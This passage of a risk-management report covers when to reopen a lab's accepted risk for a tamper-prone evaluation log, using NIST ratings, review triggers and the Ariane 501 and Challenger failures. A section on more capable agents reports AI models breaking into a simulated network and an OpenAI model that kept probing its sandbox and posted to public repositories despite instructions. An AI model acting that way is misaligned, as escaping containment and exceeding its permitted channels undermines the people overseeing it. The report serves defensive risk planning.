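The lab originally rated the log's risk Low because the overall likelihood was Low and the impact was Moderate. Suppose three other teams start using the same scores to choose their experiments. A false score could now stop work in several places, so the lab raises the impact to High. Later, the company cites the scores in a public statement that a model is safe to release. The lab then raises the impact to Very High, which NIST reserves for events with several severe or catastrophic effects.

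| Use of the log | Impact | Risk while detection works | Risk if detection has lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team chooses its own experiments | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Other teams rely on the scores | High | Low | Moderate |
| The scores support a public safety claim | Very High | Moderate | High |

The last column assumes that the check has stopped, or that nobody reads its alerts, which raises the overall likelihood to Moderate.

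When the other teams arrive, the label stays Low, but the acceptance fails anyway. The lab's criteria rule out any plausible event that harms people outside the team, and three outside teams would now suffer from a false score. The expected loss also passes its limit. If a missed event costs each of the four teams $30,000, the loss is

2 × (0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $120,000) = $27,600 a year

The limit was $25,000. Second-person approval still wouldn't pay for itself at 90% detection. But at 68%, the lower end of the range from the small detection test, the expected loss would be $79,520, and approval would cost $40,000 and save about $75,500.

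Even the Low label depends on how the newcomers behave. The original team waits about 7 days and reruns the verification before using a result. A new team that used results after 2 days, without knowing to verify them, would act on more than half of the detectable changes before the lab had corrected them. The likelihood of harm would then be about 55%, which is Moderate on NIST's scale, and the overall likelihood and the risk would also be Moderate.

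A public safety claim could also increase the number of tampering attempts. A researcher may have much more to gain from inflating a score that decides whether a product launches than one that decides next week's experiment. If the lab raised its rating for the likelihood of tampering from Moderate to High, the overall likelihood would be Moderate even if the check worked perfectly, and the risk would be High.

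### Tying triggers to the conditions

A change in the rating can't be the prompt for reopening an acceptance, because nobody recalculates a rating until something prompts them to. Relying on rating changes would also miss the arrival of the three teams and a fall in detection from 90% to 80%. That fall doubles the number of harmful events, from 0.18 to 0.36 a year, but leaves the risk at Low.

The triggers should instead come from the conditions that justified the acceptance. If the director accepted the risk partly because the harm stays inside the team, then a reader outside the team is a trigger, whatever it does to the rating. Each trigger also needs a way for the lab to notice it and a rule for what happens in the meantime, because otherwise the new use carries on while people arrange a meeting. These are invented examples for the log:

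| Trigger | How the lab notices | Until the review ends |
|---|---|---|
| New users of the data | Readers have to request access, and the lab searches company documents for copied results | The new group waits |
| Automation that shortens the time to first use | An account reads new entries at regular intervals | The program may read scores but not act on them |
| New network access | A job's test connection to an outside address succeeds | The job stops |
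| More capable coding agents | The cluster refuses any model version that is not on an approved list | Agents keep the old version |
| A failed detection test | The lab plants alterations every three months | The team reruns an evaluation before relying on it |
| An incident | The lab finds a third case of tampering in six months, or a rerun exposes a false score | The team postpones decisions that rely on the affected results |
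| A new research director | The old director's account closes | The successor has 30 days to sign or reject the acceptance |
| Expiry | The agents' write access ends on the same date | Agents cannot write to the log |

The director's written record lists most of the events that should prompt a review of the decision, but it omits new network access, a failed detection test and a change of director. The lab should add them.

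New users are probably the hardest to notice, because they may never access the log itself. A colleague can paste a score into a slide, and another group can then base its plans on that slide. The lab can find some of these people by searching for copied results, as it did when it first checked that the log was low-stakes, but only if it keeps repeating the search.

The lab has to choose how many incidents should reopen the decision. It already expects 2 tampering events a year, so reviewing the decision after every one would add little. With 90% detection, it should find an average of 0.9 events in six months. If the events are independent, it would find three or more in only about 6% of such periods, so a third is a reasonable sign that the estimate was too low. However, a single false score exposed by a rerun is worth a review.

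The threshold for a failed detection test involves a trade-off. The risk stays Low only if the lab detects at least 78% of tampering. Suppose the lab plants 20 alterations and reopens the decision after a certain number of misses:

| Reopen after | Chance of reopening if detection is still 90% | If it has fallen to 78% | If it has fallen to 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more misses | 13% | 67% | 92% |
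| 5 or more misses | 4% | 46% | 82% |

The lab should choose 4, because a needless review takes an afternoon, while an overlooked fall in detection could cost $30,000 or more. But the lab should reopen the decision immediately if the check misses even one change to an anchored entry. The check should catch every such change, so a miss means something has broken.

### When the agents become more capable

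The anchor protects the illustrative log because cluster users cannot write to the store that holds the anchor. That protection depends on both the store's access controls and how well the users, and the software they run, can get around them.

On 1 December 2026, the date on the director's hypothetical acceptance, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether AI models could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models started without a login for the company's systems and had to gain administrative control of its research network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at median costs of $168 and $429 respectively. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A lab that replaced the older model with a newer one in its coding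 agents would have much less reason to rely on the statement "cluster users cannot write to the anchor", even though it might see the change as a routine upgrade.

The test doesn't show that a coding agent would do this during ordinary work, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and told them to break in. No human defenders were watching, some of Windows' protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. For the illustrative lab, the more immediate concern is probably an intruder who steals a researcher's login and uses a capable model in the attack.

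In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for every organisation. According to Help Net Security, Haigh advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and assume it is probably out of date. He also expects models that anyone can download to reach similar abilities during 2027, since they trail the leading models by four to six months. The director's acceptance lasts until June 2027, so the lab could face intruders using such models before it expires.

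A new model may also behave differently when it meets an obstacle, so a sandbox (an environment that isolates software from other systems) that was adequate for earlier models may not be adequate for the new one. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one case it posted to public code repositories after OpenAI had told it to use only Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the model had exploited and resumed limited use.

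A lab also cannot assume that it will remain able to see what its agents do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

If every new model triggered a full review, the reviews would soon become a formality, because developers release models every few months, sometimes every few weeks. The illustrative lab could instead use a short test to decide whether a full review is necessary. It could build a copy of the cluster with dummy data and have the new model try 50 times to alter the copy's anchor. One success would show that the anchor no longer offers the protection that the director relied on. Fifty failures would be weaker evidence, because they are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%, and a better-equipped attacker might do better. They would therefore justify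 keeping the current expiry date but not extending it.

### Updating an assessment without starting again

NIST treats maintenance as the fourth step of a risk assessment, after preparing for it, carrying it out and communicating the results. The organisation identifies which risk factors to monitor, how often to check them, and which circumstances require an update. If something significant changes, it reconsiders the assessment's purpose, scope and assumptions, and decides whether to repeat every task. Otherwise, it updates only what has changed.

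This makes many reviews fairly small. When a new team asks to read the log, the illustrative lab has to reconsider the impact, the time of first use and the list of people who could be harmed. It doesn't need to repeat the detection test, because a new reader doesn't affect whether the hash check works. When the lab introduces a new coding agent, it has to re-estimate how often tampering occurs and how much of it the check catches, but usually doesn't need to change the impact.

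NIST also warns that when other parts of an organisation provide much of the protection, monitoring only the security of its systems will probably not reveal its overall risk. For example, the log's most important safeguard may be the team's habit of waiting a week and verifying a result before using it. A dashboard with 180 successful hash checks in a row would not show that the team had stopped doing this.

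NIST's Risk Management Framework gives US agencies a formal version of this practice, called ongoing authorization. The official who authorised a system decides at agreed intervals whether its risk is still acceptable, using up-to-date monitoring results. The traditional approach is to fully reauthorise the system after a fixed period, often three years. An agency can move to ongoing authorization only after it has completed an initial authorisation and set up a monitoring programme that produces the necessary evidence. Unscheduled decisions can also come in response to events such as new information about threats, a rise in the number of weaknesses found, significant changes to the system or its surroundings, or the arrival of a new authorising official.

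Ongoing authorization could appeal to a research group because it replaces one large review with many small ones. Without good monitoring, though, it is in effect a permission that never expires. The illustrative lab has only one small detection test and a few timed responses, so a fixed expiry date suits it better for now.

### Ariane 501: a justification that did not transfer

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the computer that tracked the rocket's orientation and movement. The computer's design and nearly all of its software came from the successful Ariane 4.

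The software had to convert several measurements from one number format to a smaller one, and a value too large for the smaller format would cause an error. Engineers identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of those three depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed.

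The project's partners had agreed on the decision at several contractual levels. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no justification for it in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the computer's specification. The supplier therefore tested the computer thoroughly against vibration, heat and other conditions, but not against that trajectory. Later simulations of the whole flight used a software stand-in for the computer. A ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault.

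The conversion was part of a function that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. On earlier rockets, the function allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, and launch teams had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the programme kept the function, presumably because people were reluctant to change software that worked.

The engineers seem to have believed that the three variables posed almost no risk, so calling this an accepted risk is slightly generous. Still, something similar could happen to the illustrative log. The director accepted the risk because the team uses results a week after logging them, just as the engineers left a variable unprotected because its value stayed small. Another team that copies the log's software, or only its scores, will not automatically learn why the director accepted the risk.

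Reviews can miss a conflict between a system's limits and its new use. The Ariane programme held many reviews with all the major partners and outside experts, but none fully analysed the software's limits. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board argued that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its operating restrictions, which would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. The lab could similarly add a line to every export from the log: "For internal experiment selection only. Verify before use. Acceptance expires 1 June 2027."

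The rocket was lost even though its computer detected the error. The specification required the computer to report the failure and shut down, on the assumption that any fault would be a random hardware failure and that the backup would take over. But the backup ran the same software and had already stopped for the same reason. Without reliable guidance, the rocket swerved and broke up.

A response to a failed check may be safe in one setting and harmful in another. Blocking everyone from reading the example log after a failed check is sensible when the worst result is a delayed experiment. But suppose a monitoring system later uses the log to select models for close supervision, and applies no supervision when it cannot read the log. The same block would then leave models that need supervision without it. Whenever the log gains a new user, the lab should ask what happens to that user both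 when the check fails and when it misses tampering.

### Gradual changes that no trigger catches

Ariane 5 was obviously a new rocket, but many systems change gradually, with no single change large enough to prompt a review.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this can happen. It studies the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past rubber seals called O-rings in a booster rocket joint. Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated, judged the damage tolerable and kept flying. More damage followed on later flights, and each successful flight made it easier to treat damage as normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and their analyses seemed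 reasonable to them at the time.

The main criticism of Vaughan's account is that it gives too much weight to culture and too little to power. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the forecast cold, and their managers overruled them. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the launch decision was an exercise of organisational power, and that an explanation based on culture obscures this. At least some of the engineers still did not see the danger as normal that evening. Perrow's account seems more convincing for the decision that night, though Vaughan's seems more convincing for the years of gradual acceptance before it.

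The two explanations call for different remedies. If people gradually stop noticing a problem, it helps to compare each review with the original limits and not with the previous review. Suppose detection on the illustrative log falls by four percentage points at each renewal:

| Review | Detection rate | Harmful events a year | Expected loss a year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original acceptance | 90% | 0.18 | $9,600 | Low |
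| First renewal | 86% | 0.25 | $11,840 | Low |
| Second renewal | 82% | 0.32 | $14,080 | Low |
| Third renewal | 78% | 0.40 | $16,320 | Low |

Each fall looks minor, and a test with 20 planted alterations would probably not reveal it. After the third renewal, the rating is still Low and the expected loss is still below $25,000, but harmful events have more than doubled. A director who compared the third renewal only with the second would see an increase of $2,240. The original figures should therefore stay on the record beside the new ones.

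Comparing figures won't help if a manager overrules people who know about the problem, so in that case the lab needs to protect disagreement. The director's record mentions a reviewer who rated the likelihood of harm as Moderate. At renewal, the lab should ask that reviewer again and let them take the objection to someone who does not depend on the team's results. This matters most just before a deadline, when postponing a decision is hardest.

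### Reviews when a system moves to a new stage

Some AI developers now require a review when a system's use changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into research, when staff train and test it in sandboxes; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when the company releases it to customers. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage.

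At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. During training, when the company is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding systems. An internal safety group may review these judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

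OpenAI doesn't treat the research stage as low-stakes. After a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. It now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape containment. This amounts to a detection test that, unlike a fixed set of planted alterations, gets harder as the models improve.

The illustrative lab could apply the same idea to its data. It would first approve a score only for choosing the team's experiments. The score would need a separate review before another team relied on it, and a stricter review with two independent reruns before it supported a release or a public claim.

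Stage reviews work best when moving a system forward requires a visible step, such as releasing a model. But a score can reach a new stage without anyone deciding to move it, such as when a researcher mentions it in a meeting or a product manager finds an old chart. It is therefore safest to do the final review when the score is used. Whoever signs a release decision or a public safety claim should have to list the scores it relies on and confirm that each one has passed the stricter review.
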